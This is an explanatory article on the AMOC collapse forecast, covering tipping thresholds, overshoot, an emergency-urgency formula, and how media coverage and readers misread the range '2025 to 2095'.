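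- Impact: people feel the effects, such as colder winters in northern Europe.
- Last useful action: the latest date at which a particular measure can still make a difference.

The dates need not come in this order. Commitment comes after the threshold if the AMOC can still recover from a short crossing, and before it if people can no longer avoid the emissions that will push the AMOC across.

Most climate simulations end in 2100, too early to show the later dates. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) examines ten models with some runs extended to 2300 or 2500. In these long simulations, mentioned earlier, the AMOC always shuts down if emissions are high.

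In those runs, deep mixing, the winter sinking of cold surface water, stops around the middle of this century. It declines about 30 years before the AMOC on average. The AMOC then takes 50 to 100 years to shut down, weakening from 14 to 26 sverdrups in the late 20th century to 1 to 6. Winds still drive a shallow circulation in the top 200 metres, but the Atlantic carries only 20 to 40% as much heat north as it does today.

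The IPCC calls a change abrupt if it takes a few decades or less, so Drijfhout and colleagues argue that a shutdown this slow shouldn't be called abrupt.

The effects may arrive long before the shutdown is complete. In many models, the North Atlantic cools rapidly once deep mixing stops south of Greenland, and Drijfhout and colleagues expect serious consequences for society even if the AMOC does not collapse. But if emissions are high, global warming can outweigh the cooling in the region.

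The date when a collapse becomes unavoidable is the hardest to find. Drijfhout and colleagues think that the end of deep mixing, which happens within the next decade or two in many models, pushes the AMOC into its final decline. In one model, however, the AMOC behaves almost the same with low emissions as with high ones, which suggests that it passed its tipping point before 2050 or even around the start of this century. Modellers ran another model 14 times with the same intermediate emissions but slightly different starting conditions. The AMOC shut down in two runs and recovered in the other 12, so in that model, whether those emissions lead to a collapse depends on chance.

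Ocean measurements show that deep mixing has weakened over the past 5 to 10 years. This could be the start of the decline or natural variation.

Emissions still make a large difference. In every extended run where the AMOC had weakened to less than about 10 sverdrups by 2100, it later shut down. Drijfhout and colleagues applied this threshold to the models that stop in 2100. According to the figures corrected a month later in Drijfhout (2025), *Corrigendum*, 70% of all the models are heading for a shutdown under high emissions, 37% under intermediate emissions and 25% under low emissions. These are shares of models, which often have the same flaws, so they aren't probabilities. They fit the view of Stefan Rahmstorf, one of the study's authors, who said in a Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research release that fast cuts would greatly reduce the risk but that it is too late to eliminate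 it.

### Crossing the threshold and coming back

A system that responds slowly can pass its threshold and still recover if conditions improve before it has moved far. Researchers call this temporary crossing an overshoot. In the ball-and-valley picture, the valley disappears and the ball starts to roll, but the valley forms again before the ball has gone too far.

Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, calculated how long various parts of the climate system could withstand warming beyond their thresholds. They concluded that the world might avoid tipping any of them if it stayed above 1.5°C of warming for less than 30 years and never reached 2.5°C. That isn't very reassuring for the AMOC, because the central estimate of its threshold is 4°C, and a calculation using central estimates therefore never has it crossing the threshold. If the real threshold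 is nearer the bottom of the 1.4 to 8°C range, whether the AMOC collapses could depend on how long an overshoot it can withstand.

In *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements*, a review of this research, Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026) write that if the excess over the threshold doubles, the time spent beyond it must fall to a quarter to keep the risk the same. In their example, 0.1°C above the threshold for 100 years is as risky as 0.2°C above it for 25 years.

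This seems to be the wrong way round. Suppose that in the Ditlevsens' equation λ rises past zero and falls back again in a smooth arch (a parabola). The ball then survives as long as

A × P × D² < 4

where P is the furthest that λ gets above zero and D is the number of years it stays above. Doubling the time therefore means cutting the excess to a quarter, but doubling the excess shortens the safe time by only about 30%. In the review's example, 0.2°C would be as risky for 71 years as 0.1°C for 100.

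With the values the Ditlevsens fitted, and a push that weakens as fast as it grew, the AMOC could stay past its threshold for only about eight years and still recover. The real limit is probably longer, because the equation describes sea surface temperatures, which respond within months, and the deep ocean responds much more slowly. The review gives about 50 years as the timescale for an AMOC collapse, with a range of 15 to 300, and adds that in models it usually takes more than a century. However, deep mixing south of Greenland can collapse in about 10 years. If the end of mixing commits the AMOC to collapse, a long overshoot may not be safe.

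There are other reasons not to rely on an overshoot:

- A fast overshoot can be more dangerous than a slower one, as a simple model of the AMOC has shown, because of rate-induced tipping.
- Coming back requires people to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale. The review considers a return to 1.5°C by 2100 realistic only if warming peaks at about 1.8°C, whereas current policies lead to about 2.6°C.
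- Scientists have no method that can show that a system has crossed its threshold before it starts to change state.

Börner and Dijkstra, in *To tip or not to tip*, distinguish crossing a threshold from tipping. Tipping can happen long after the crossing or without one, and a brief crossing may not cause it. The year that the Ditlevsens estimate may therefore not be the year in which the outcome is settled.

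### A formula for emergencies

Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, a comment article in Nature, proposed a way to combine the size of a danger with the time left to prevent it. They define an emergency, E, as risk multiplied by urgency:

E = p × D × τ / T

- p is the probability of the event and D is the damage it would do. Insurers define risk as the product of the two.
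- τ (tau) is the reaction time, which is how long people need to respond once they have the warning.
- T is the intervention time, which is how long they have left to avoid the bad outcome.

Dividing τ by T gives the urgency, the share of the remaining time that the response will use up.

Suppose a change in the climate is 40 years away, and preventing it would take 30 years of emissions cuts. Suppose also that a city's flood barrier will wear out in 20 years, and engineers need two years to replace it. To compare urgency alone, assume both events are equally likely and would do the same damage.

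| | Climate change event | Flood barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (p) | 20% | 20% |
| Damage (D), in arbitrary units | 100 | 100 |
| Reaction time (τ) | 30 years | 2 years |
| Time left (T) | 40 years | 20 years |
| Urgency (τ / T) | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Emergency (E) | 15 | 2 |

Neither event is imminent in the everyday sense of near and likely. The barrier will fail in half the time, but the city can wait 18 years before starting work. The world must start cutting emissions within 10 years.

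Lenton and colleagues put the reaction time for climate change at 30 years at best, which is the time needed to reach net zero emissions. At the end of 2026, the Ditlevsens' central estimate of 2065 leaves 39 years, which gives an urgency of 0.77. With the old central estimate of 2057, it would be 0.97. The correction cut the chance of a crossing in the next five years to about a tenth on the illustrative curves, but lowered the urgency by only about a fifth. Someone who thought in 2023 that the forecast justified cutting emissions has little reason to change their mind based on the new dates alone.

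### Testing the formula

The urgency could be far from its central estimate. It is 2.7 if the threshold is crossed in 2037, the first year of the corrected range, and 0.36 if it is crossed in 2109, the last. On the illustrative curve, there is about a 32% chance that the threshold is less than 30 years away, in which case even emissions cuts that began immediately would not reach net zero before the crossing. With the rival estimates, this figure would be much higher or lower.

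The urgency also depends on which of the five dates ends the countdown. If the loss of deep mixing commits the AMOC to collapse in 10 to 20 years, the urgency is between 1.5 and 3. It is lower if the AMOC can withstand an overshoot, because the countdown then continues past the threshold.

The probability is just as uncertain. Using the illustrative curve's 95% chance of a crossing before 2100 instead of the sceptic's 19% makes E five times larger. The formula also doesn't specify what period p covers. If p is the chance of a crossing this century, a later date both lowers p and lengthens T, so the delay counts twice.

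Lenton and colleagues don't put a number on the damage or give a value of E above which a situation counts as an emergency. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a co-author, described the formula in a press release from the Potsdam institute PIK as a way to fathom how far the world has gone towards disaster. Without units, though, the formula can only rank dangers whose damage people can compare, as in the table.

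The ratio also leaves out how much time there is to decide. A ship that needs three hours to turn and will reach the rocks in four has an urgency of 0.75, the same as the event 40 years away, but the captain has one hour to decide and the world has ten years. Subtracting τ from T gives the time left to decide, and anyone using the formula should look at both this difference and the ratio.

The reaction time isn't fixed either. Emissions cuts slow warming from the first year, so part of the benefit comes long before net zero. But in some climate models, the world keeps warming after emissions stop, which would make 30 years too short.

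The formula works worst when the ratio passes one. Lenton and colleagues write that "we have lost control" in that case, and that this may already be true of some tipping points. But as T shrinks towards zero, E grows without limit, so the most hopeless case gets the highest score. A doctor with one free bed wouldn't choose patients this way, and the formula doesn't include another way to set priorities.

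Lenton and colleagues do suggest slowing the damage, a response outside the formula. They estimate that a doomed Greenland ice sheet could take 10,000 years to melt at 1.5°C of warming but less than 1,000 years above 2°C. People could still choose between those two outcomes after the threshold is crossed.

The formula would work better if it calculated urgency separately for each measure, using that measure's reaction time and last useful date. For the AMOC, that would mean one calculation for preventing it from crossing its threshold and another for preparing for the effects. If the AMOC crossed its threshold in 2065 and took 50 to 100 years to shut down, a country that needed 30 years to adapt its farms and heating would have an urgency of only 0.2 to 0.3, measured to the end of the shutdown. The real figure would be higher because the effects could start earlier, but the country would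 still have time to act after it was too late to save the AMOC.

### Do deadlines convey urgency well?

A last useful date sounds like a deadline, and some researchers think climate deadlines do harm. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) traced the popular claim that the world had "12 years" left to an IPCC report from October 2018. The IPCC had estimated that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years later, if it continued at the same rate. News reports used only 2030 and presented it as the deadline for avoiding catastrophe, although the IPCC was estimating when warming would reach a certain level.

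Asayama and colleagues worry that a deadline suggests a cliff edge, while most of the harm will probably build up gradually. When the date passes and nothing dramatic happens, people may stop believing the science. In 2017, for example, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in Nature that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions rose or even stayed level after 2020. Legal Planet marked the essay's third anniversary with *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020), which discussed what should happen now that the time was up. Anyone who took the deadline literally could have concluded that further effort was pointless.

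Asayama and colleagues also expect politicians under pressure to move the deadline instead of meeting it. Politicians could redefine the target to allow an overshoot, or "borrow" time with solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight but leaves the carbon dioxide in the air. The language of emergency could also help justify authoritarian measures.

These are mostly predictions about how people will behave, and Asayama and colleagues offer little evidence that they have come true. They also acknowledge that the "12 years" may have increased the sense of urgency, since the youth climate movement emerged soon afterwards. But their warning applies to the 2035 start date that opened this section, because subtracting 30 years from the whole corrected range gives a latest start between 2007 and 2079. Anyone who announced "we have until 2035" would again be treating an uncertain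 date as a fixed deadline.

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, make a similar case against talk of tipping points. They agree that cutting emissions is urgent, but object that tipping points frighten people without giving them anything definite to do. Psychologists have found that people are most likely to act on threats that seem certain and close, and a tipping point is usually neither. It also doesn't arrive as a visible disaster, like a flood, that could push governments to act.

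Kopp and colleagues cite the AMOC as a system whose threshold may not exist in the form people imagine, because the same emissions can lead to a collapse in one model run and not in another. They also found that people often mistake 1.5°C, a target that governments negotiated, for a physical tipping point. If the world passes 1.5°C and nothing visibly tips, scientists may lose credibility over a forecast they never made. Kopp and colleagues prefer the term "potential surprises".

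The evidence that tipping-point language backfires is thin. Kopp and colleagues cite a British survey in which people had less confidence in society's ability to deal with tipping points than with climate change in general. They also cite an experiment in which people who read about tipping points and people who read about gradual climate change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. Kopp and colleagues present the link between tipping-point language and fear and despair as a hypothesis for others to test.

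Timothy Lenton told the news site Grist that the paper misrepresented the work he and others had done to clarify the term "tipping point", and that readers could wrongly conclude that tipping points don't exist. In his experience, the idea helps people understand the risks. Kopp told Grist that he wants scientists to keep talking about these dangers but to describe them differently.

Börner and Dijkstra accept part of the criticism. They warn that tipping theory could go the way of catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that became fashionable in the 1970s and lost its reputation after people applied it too loosely. They propose a stricter definition, under which a tipping event is a lasting change of state that feeds on itself and that researchers can test for in data. According to Climate Matters' *Is Climate Overshoot the New Tipping Points?*, a post on a University of Hamburg blog,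 some climate researchers are retreating to the better-defined idea of overshoot. But politicians can use overshoot to put off the deadline, which is the weakness Asayama and colleagues described.

Kopp and colleagues propose a useful test for any warning about a tipping point, which is to ask what people would do if, and only if, they knew it was about to happen. For most tipping points, they find little besides emergency geoengineering and faster emission cuts, and ordinary warming already justifies the cuts. But tipping points can also affect how far the cuts should go. Lenton and colleagues point out that some economists who assumed tipping points were very unlikely calculated that the best policy was to let the world warm by 3°C. When economists assume a higher probability, the same kind of model puts the best limit at 1.5°C.

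## How did the range become "as early as 2025"?

The year 2025 was the start of the Ditlevsens' 95% range. The journal's publisher wrote "as early as 2025" in a press release, and the Guardian put the phrase in a headline. A design magazine described the Gulf Stream as disappearing "by 2025".

### The words in the paper

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen describe the timing of the collapse in several ways. Their title calls it "forthcoming", without a date, the abstract puts it "around mid-century", and the discussion calls it "imminent". The year 2025 appears only in the body of the paper, which says a transition is "most likely to occur around 2025-2095". The American news site Common Dreams quoted that wording. "Most likely" is an odd phrase here, because a 95% range covers nearly every year the model allows, not just the most likely ones.

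The discussion also dates the tipping to "as soon as mid-century". That phrase makes the central estimate sound like the earliest date, although the range in brackets after it originally began 25 years before mid-century. The Daily Climate's *Scientists predict collapse of key Atlantic Ocean current by 2057* makes a similar slip by describing a collapse "as early as 2057".

The draft gave the tipping point as "around 2057". One of the journal's reviewers wrote in the *Peer Review File* that this number implied too much precision and "invites misleading headlines", and suggested giving a range in the abstract or writing that there was a significant risk by mid-century. The Ditlevsens agreed, put "around mid-century" in the abstract and kept the range for the main text. Journalists still found both 2057 and the range, and many led with 2025, the first year of the range, which is a worse guide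 to the forecast than 2057.

The same reviewer objected to the phrase "approaching the tipping point", explaining that a train approaches a station only when it is close, not during the whole journey. The Ditlevsens changed the phrase to "moving towards", adding that English is not their native language. None of the three reviewers commented on "imminent", which implies that the tipping point is even closer.

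### Two press releases

In its press release, the University of Copenhagen gave the most likely year, 2057, but wrote that the AMOC "will collapse". Springer Nature, the journal's publisher, kept "could" in its release, which Scimex reproduces, but gave no central year, only "around the middle of the century, or potentially any time from 2025 onwards". The publisher also wrote that the Ditlevsens suggest the AMOC "could shut down or collapse as early as 2025 and no later than 2095".

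Springer Nature's release left out the 95% confidence level, which made both ends of the range look firmer than they are. It presented the lower limit as a date for a possible collapse and the upper limit as a date by which collapse was guaranteed. On the illustrative curve for the original range, the AMOC had a 0.7% chance of reaching its threshold during 2025 and a 2.5% chance of reaching it after 2095. The release therefore warned about 2025 but ruled out a crossing after 2095, which was more than three times as likely.

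The forecast event also changed, from the AMOC tipping in the Ditlevsens' estimate to the currents shutting down in the release. Peter Ditlevsen expects the currents to take 30 years to stop after the AMOC tips, according to *Collasso AMOC, punto di non ritorno e gelo sull'Europa* (Ruggieri, 2026), an interview for the Italian weather site MeteoWeb. At that speed, the AMOC would have had to tip in about 1995 to shut down in 2025.

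Journalists could read criticism of the release on the day the paper came out. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper warning of a collapse*, the oceanographer Penny Holliday thought the release reflected the science on the whole, but she called two of its statements inaccurate. She also found the paper's title more sensational than its contents.

One was that measurements since 2004 show the AMOC weakening. Holliday pointed out that it slowed between 2004 and 2012 and has gradually strengthened since. She traced the error to the paper, though the paper's current text reports a decline only for 2004 to 2012. If the original text did too, the publisher left out the end of a range of years here as well.

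The other was "as early as 2025 and no later than 2095". Holliday noted that the Ditlevsens' results for their three versions of the temperature record together ran from 2024 to 2180. So "no later than 2095" was wrong even if the model was right, because the dates also depended on how the temperatures were prepared. Levke Caesar, an oceanographer at the University of Bremen, told Harmsen that nobody should read the study as claiming that the AMOC will collapse by 2095 at the latest.

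### From the releases to the headlines

Damian Carrington covered the study for the Guardian, and Laura Paddison covered it for CNN in *A crucial system of ocean currents is heading for a collapse*. Mother Jones republished Wired's *Is the Collapse of a Critical Atlantic Current Really Imminent?*, and the Italian design magazine Domus ran *Gulf Stream could disappear by 2025, with tremendous consequences for climate*.

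| Story | Date in the headline | Central estimate in the text | 2095 in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrington, the Guardian | "as early as 2025" | 2050 | End of the estimated timescale |
| Paddison, CNN | None | "around the middle of the century" | "no later than 2095" |
| Wired | None | None | "no later than 2095" |
| Domus | "by 2025" | None | "at best in 2095" |

The Guardian's headline was "Gulf Stream could collapse as early as 2025, study suggests". Carrington gave the full range and the central estimate in his fourth sentence, and in his sixth he reported that other scientists thought the uncertainties were too large for a reliable date. He also explained that the estimate assumes emissions keep rising as they have so far. So readers who got past the headline were quite well informed.

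The Irish Examiner's *Gulf Stream could collapse as early as 2025, study suggests* is the same article behind a paywall. Readers who have used up their free articles see only the first three sentences, and the range comes just after them. The Irish Times' *Gulf stream could collapse for first time in 12,000 years* (2023) is also the same article, but its editors put the range and the central estimate in the subheading.

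The headline also dropped the word "system". Carrington had written that the "Gulf Stream system", another name for the AMOC, could collapse. The omission made the headline about the wrong current, the Gulf Stream. Caesar told journalists that it was very important to distinguish the two.

CNN handled the dates better at first. Paddison wrote that the AMOC could collapse around the middle of the century, "or even as early as 2025", which puts the central estimate first and marks 2025 as an extreme. She also reported that Peter Ditlevsen thought a collapse was most likely between 2039 and 2070, which is probably the paper's original 66% range. In between, however, she repeated Springer Nature's "as early as 2025 and no later than 2095" and added that the Ditlevsens predicted this "with high confidence". In the paper, that phrase refers to a tipping around mid-century.

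Wired reported that the collapse "isn't just possible, but imminent". Neither press release contains the word "imminent", so it probably came from the paper's discussion. The story has no central estimate, but most of it is about researchers who doubt the result. One of them, Nicholas Foukal of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, compared the forecast to predicting a hurricane without ever having seen one.

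Domus seems to have relied on Wired. Both have the Arctic warming four and a half times faster than the rest of the planet and losing 150 billion tons of ice a year, and both compare Europe's future weather with Canada's. But Domus left out the doubters, and its headline changed "as early as 2025", which means in 2025 or later, to "by 2025", which means in 2025 or sooner. The page's web address even included the claim that the Gulf Stream was "likely" to collapse by 2025. On the curve for the original range, the chance of a crossing by the end of 2025 was about 3%, and the IPCC uses "likely" for 66% or more.

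Smaller sites made the same changes. Research Career, an Australian site, reported that the currents face "imminent collapse" and that they could collapse "by 2025", though it gave the range further down. SubjectToClimate, a site for schools, gave "as soon as 2025" without the range, under a title that called the shutdown "expected". ChemistryViews joined two sentences from the publisher's release and described the collapse as "likely" around mid-century and certain by 2095.

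Other editors left out 2025. Springer Nature's own headline had the AMOC collapsing "by mid-century", and Science Media Centre Spain's *The main current system of the Atlantic Ocean could collapse* (2023) gave the same timing in slightly different words. Michigan Public (2023), a radio network, used the subheading "When is still a big question" and quoted Foukal, who thought that even whether the AMOC will collapse "is still a question".

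### What other scientists told journalists

The Science Media Centre's page has comments from fourteen scientists, some gathered by its sister organisations in Germany and Spain. Most doubted that sea surface temperatures can stand in for the AMOC, or that the data are good enough for this purpose. None singled out 2025 as a likely date.

Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter gave one of the most favourable responses. He thought the Ditlevsens had made important improvements to the method, and called the result alarming. He said that if warming continues at the current rate, tipping becomes possible in a couple of years and "almost certain" before the end of the century. This is a fair summary of the original range, because he kept the condition about warming and wrote "almost" where the release had a guarantee. Jeffrey Kargel of the Planetary Science Institute thought the "modelled imminence"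 was the most worrying part of the paper.

Stefan Rahmstorf described the early years differently, writing that scientists "can't even rule out" crossing a tipping point in the next decade or two. This is logically close to "could happen as early as", but it makes clear that the problem is a lack of knowledge, and it doesn't depend on where one study's range begins.

Jochem Marotzke of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology wrote that the confident forecast "has feet of clay". He accepted the mathematics but not the equation, because it contains a kind of tipping point that more comprehensive climate models don't show. He advised reporters to include the uncertainties the paper leaves out. Ben Booth of the UK's Met Office pointed out that volcanoes and industrial pollution have also affected North Atlantic temperatures. Andrew Watson of the University of Exeter thought the warning signs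 might be real but come from something milder, such as a shift in where water sinks.

Johanna Baehr of the University of Hamburg went further than most, saying she didn't think the results applied to the real AMOC at all. She also doubted that a purely mathematical analysis helps draw attention to climate change. Like Lenton, she still wanted drastic emissions cuts.

### What the Ditlevsens thought of the coverage

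The siblings spoke to more than 70 journalists in a short time, starting with The New York Times. "We are actually a bit sad about 2025", Peter Ditlevsen told Harmsen ten days after publication. Susanne Ditlevsen was also unhappy with how people had used 2057 and thought they might have taken it "a little too literally". She later described being overwhelmed by the attention, "and then of course from all the weirdos", as quoted in The Daily Climate.

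She told The Conversation that their main message was that there is a considerable, or at least underestimated, risk of a collapse much earlier than scientists had thought. That message doesn't include a date, and much of the criticism of the study doesn't apply to it.

The Ditlevsens were partly responsible for the headlines, though. They published the range without warning that its first years were very improbable, and they chose the word "imminent" themselves. Peter Ditlevsen told CNN that they were "very confident that this is a robust result". Susanne Ditlevsen was more guarded with Wired, saying that she had checked the results many times and believed they were right, but that they might be wrong and she hoped they were.

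### A claim that is hard to get wrong

Even if no collapse happened by the end of 2095, the Guardian's headline would not be proved false, because "could" allows for nothing happening. A collapse in 2024 would have contradicted "as early as 2025", but it would have been only weak evidence against the Ditlevsens' estimate, whose range left a small chance of an earlier crossing. The headline also ends with "study suggests", so strictly speaking it is a claim about a paper. A correction to the code made the headline out of date, because the study no longer suggests 2025.

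Saying that a collapse "could" come as early as 2025 tells the reader little, because almost nothing can contradict it. "Could" fits a 0.7% chance as well as a 50% chance. The same range would have supported the headline "Gulf Stream could last until 2095, study suggests", which is just as true but leaves the opposite impression. Even the sceptics' calculations would support a similar headline, since the Bayesian range from Morr and colleagues would give "as early as 2055".

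The publisher's "no later than 2095" is too strong a claim, whereas its "as early as 2025" is too weak to be wrong. A collapse in 2096, or none at all, would refute the 2095 claim, but nobody can check until then.

Reporting the early end of a range is useful because people who plan for disasters need to know about bad cases as well as typical ones. But they also need to know how likely the bad cases are. Like "as early as 2025", "a 0.7% chance in 2025" wouldn't be proved wrong by one quiet year, but readers could compare it with other risks and, over many such forecasts, count how often the events happened.

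### The coverage since 2025

In February 2025, the year named in the 2023 headline, the Guardian ran *Total collapse of vital Atlantic currents unlikely this century*, a story on the 34-model study by Baker and colleagues. It links to the 2023 story and is careful about the uncertainty on both sides, but someone who saw only the headlines would have thought that scientists had changed their minds within 19 months.

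Much of the apparent reversal came from the word "collapse". A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre explained that the 2025 study by Baker and colleagues used it for a circulation that stops completely or reverses, whereas earlier studies had used it for a greatly weakened one. In *How will media report on this new AMOC study?* (2025), Rahmstorf blamed the study's title and the press releases from Nature and the Met Office for giving confusing messages. This time the title and releases made the danger look smaller, which suggests that such confusion comes more from compressing results than from a preference for alarming stories.

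Later headlines dealt more with likelihood than with dates. The Guardian's *Collapse of critical Atlantic current is no longer low-likelihood, study finds* has no year in its title, so it can't mislead readers about the next few years. But journalists can misreport likelihoods too. climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (2026) reviews the coverage of a study which projected that the AMOC would weaken by 51% by 2100. Some journalists confused that figure with a separate estimate that the chance of tipping this century is more than 50%. Others confused tipping with collapse, as some had in 2023.

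Some headlines also sound certain again. In August 2026, BBC Science Focus ran Kalvelage's article under a headline that described the currents as "set to collapse". Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* describes the AMOC as "much closer to collapse than scientists thought", although two oceanographers stress in the article that the size and timing of the decline are still uncertain.

Six weeks after the BBC Science Focus headline, Olenska and Rasmussen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Atlantic Ocean currents can recover from severe climate weakening, study finds*, on the simulations by Guo and colleagues in which the AMOC recovers when the world cools. Chuncheng Guo complained that the media often present the AMOC as either collapsing or almost unaffected by warming, according to the Danish news agency Ritzau's *Frygtet kollaps af vigtige havstrømme i Atlanterhavet kan vendes*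 (2026).

The August 2025 correction seems to have gone almost unreported. Scimex's page doesn't mention it. MeteoWeb is a rare exception among news outlets. Ruggieri's interview there mentions that the median date has moved, and in its headline Peter Ditlevsen calls 2060 to 2070 the most probable period.

That is much better than "as early as 2025", because it is based on the central estimate and the headline includes the 30 years the currents would take to stop. But it makes the forecast look more precise than it is. On the illustrative curve for the corrected range, the AMOC has only about a 24% chance of reaching its threshold in the eleven years described as "most probable".

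## How do readers understand a range of years?

Some readers of a range such as 2025 to 2095 will mistake the first year for the likely date, and others will wrongly take the 70-year width as a sign that scientists don't know much. Psychologists have found both tendencies in experiments on climate forecasts. Most of those experiments used ranges of amounts, such as degrees of warming, so applying the results to years takes some inference.

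### "When, not if"

Scientists can express the same projection as a range of amounts or a range of years. For example, a graph of future warming might show the likely paths as a grey band, all of them rising. A vertical cut through the band at 2065 gives a range of temperatures, 1.6 to 2.4°C. A horizontal cut at 2°C gives a range of years, 2054 to 2083.

Ballard and Lewandowsky (2015), in *When, not if*, suspected that people would find a range of years more worrying than a range of amounts. Someone who sees a range of 1.6 to 2.4°C can hope for 1.6°C, but someone who reads that the world will warm by 2°C, sooner or later, has no milder outcome to hope for. In their experiment, which covered warming, sea-level rise, ocean acidification and the loss of Arctic sea ice, people who saw ranges of years judged the threat more serious and supported government action more strongly than people who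 saw ranges of amounts.

The result did not hold up in two attempts to repeat it, both of which Ballard and Lewandowsky helped with (Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2019, *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?*). The paper points out that the original experiment kept only the 189 people who passed its attention checks. The introduction to the ranges of amounts was also more than twice as long as the one for the ranges of years, which may have made the years easier to take in.

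The first new experiment had 513 American adults. One group read that the world would warm by 2.9 to 4.3°F by 2065, and a second read that it would warm by 3.6°F (2°C) between 2054 and 2083. Two more groups read about a smaller rise at a nearer date, by 2035 or between 2027 and 2045. A fifth group saw no forecasts and answered only the closing questions. The other four groups also saw a matching forecast of sea-level rise, and rated on nine-point scales how certain they were that the projections would come true and how much they worried about them. Neither the kind of range nor the nearness of the date made a significant difference. Among the 111 people in these groups who passed every attention check, the average worry rating for the later projections was 5.86 for both kinds of range.

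The second experiment used invented diseases and no graphs. For one disease, Laerosis, each of 214 Americans read either that between 9 and 14 in every 100 adults in Africa would have it by 2027, or that 12 in every 100 would have it at some point between 2025 and 2030. Average concern across the diseases was 5.78 for the ranges of years and 5.73 for the ranges of amounts. The data were about 11 times more likely if the format made no difference than if it did.

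These experiments are the closest to the AMOC forecast, and they suggest that a range of years doesn't in itself alarm people. But the reported results cover certainty and concern, not which year people expected or whether they thought the first year as likely as the middle one. In the first experiment, the nearer dates also came with smaller rises. A near date may have worried people more while the smaller rise worried them less, so the result doesn't show how readers would react to the same collapse in 2025 instead of 2037.

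Many people also found the graphs hard to read, or didn't try. Before the main task, participants practised on a graph of emperor penguin numbers. One version marked 2050 and 2080 as the earliest and latest likely years for the population to fall to 2,000 pairs. Only 36% answered both practice questions correctly. About the same share passed all three attention checks, so carelessness probably explains some of the wrong answers.

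### From amounts to years

A range of years for crossing a threshold covers every projection only if every projection crosses it. That may be nearly true for 2°C of warming under a given emissions scenario. It isn't true for the AMOC, because in some models the circulation never reaches a threshold. Those projections have no crossing year, so the range leaves them out.

In the disease experiment, the forecasters stated that they knew the increase would come and that "the only question is when". Someone who reads that the AMOC will collapse between 2025 and 2095 also gets the message that the collapse is certain and only its timing is unknown. Believing this is probably the most serious error that a range of years encourages, and the experiments on amounts can't reveal it.

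The worst outcome in a range of years is also at the low end, while for warming and sea level it is at the high end. And because the years arrive one by one, readers can start checking the forecast before the range ends. A forecast of warming in 2100 can't be checked for a long time, but the first year of the Ditlevsens' range began only 18 months after the paper came out, and readers could look for a collapse then.

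### Is every year equally likely?

Susanne Ditlevsen's complaint that people gave every year the same probability fits what psychologists have found with other ranges. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of how likely people think the different values in a range are. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people saw ranges with no information about how likely each value was, and chose whether all values were equally likely, the middle was more likely, or the ends were more likely.

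Most answers were split fairly evenly between "all equal" and "the middle", and a small share were for the ends. People who were better with numbers tended to choose the middle. The pattern was similar for ranges of a quantity, such as temperature, and ranges of an event's probability, so it is reasonable to expect much the same for years.

Fewer people chose "all equal" or "the ends" when the range came with a best estimate and a confidence level. Springer Nature's press release left out the 95% confidence level, so journalists who relied on it had little to correct the impression that every year in the range was equally likely.

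Students of statistics make the same mistake. In *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, 14 of the 24 students interviewed thought that the true value was equally likely to be anywhere in a confidence interval. The researchers then showed them a "cat's eye", a picture of the interval that bulges in the middle, where the true value is more plausible. Eleven of the 14 changed their minds. One student still objected that the true value could be anywhere in the range and that the picture "doesn't tell me why" some places are less likely. That student's view was quite close to Neyman's, which was that an interval, once calculated, either contains the true value or doesn't.

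People also tend to treat the ends of a range as hard edges. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews experiments in which people learned the actual outcome and judged whether the forecast had been right. They judged it correct for nearly every outcome inside the range, including one exactly at the end, but their ratings dropped sharply just outside it. The confidence level made no difference at the ends. If people judge years the same way, most would call the original forecast right for an AMOC threshold crossing in 2095 and wrong for one in 2096, although the two years are almost equally improbable on the illustrative curve.

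Most readers probably won't take much account of the "95%" either. Teigen describes a study in which software developers estimated how long tasks would take. Their ranges were equally wide whether they had to be 90%, 75% or 50% sure. Because this evidence is about lengths of time, it is closer to calendar years than evidence about temperature is.

Training seems to help very little. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* describes a test in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. Only about 2% marked all six as false, compared with the 1.6% expected if everyone had tossed a coin for each statement. More experienced people did no better. Other researchers have criticised the test's design, partly because it included no true statements.

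### Why a wide range sounds less certain

A forecast of between −35 and +35°C in Oslo tomorrow will almost certainly be right, but the range is too wide to help anyone decide what to pack. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues use this example in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely* to distinguish two kinds of certainty. A wide range is more likely to contain the true value, but it leaves readers less certain what that value is.

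Researchers tested how people interpret wide and narrow ranges in five experiments with 923 people, who were students in Britain and Norway and paid online workers in the United States. Each person saw forecasts from two fictional teams of climate scientists. For example, one team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C by the end of the century and the other 2.2 to 5.4°C. When asked which forecast conveyed more uncertainty, most people chose the one with the wider range.

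When people were asked which range was more likely or more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one, and about a quarter chose the narrow one. The wide range contains the narrow one, so it can't be less likely to be right. Telling people that the ranges covered different countries or parts of the world, which would be a good reason for a wide range, didn't change their answers. In one experiment, people also leaned towards the team with the narrow range when rating which was more competent and trustworthy.

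In a sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained both ideas to 105 students in Oslo, using sea-level rise ranges of 20 to 60 cm and 30 to 50 cm. The students still found it more natural to connect a wide range with uncertainty than with being right, though the average gap was only 0.42 points on seven-point scales.

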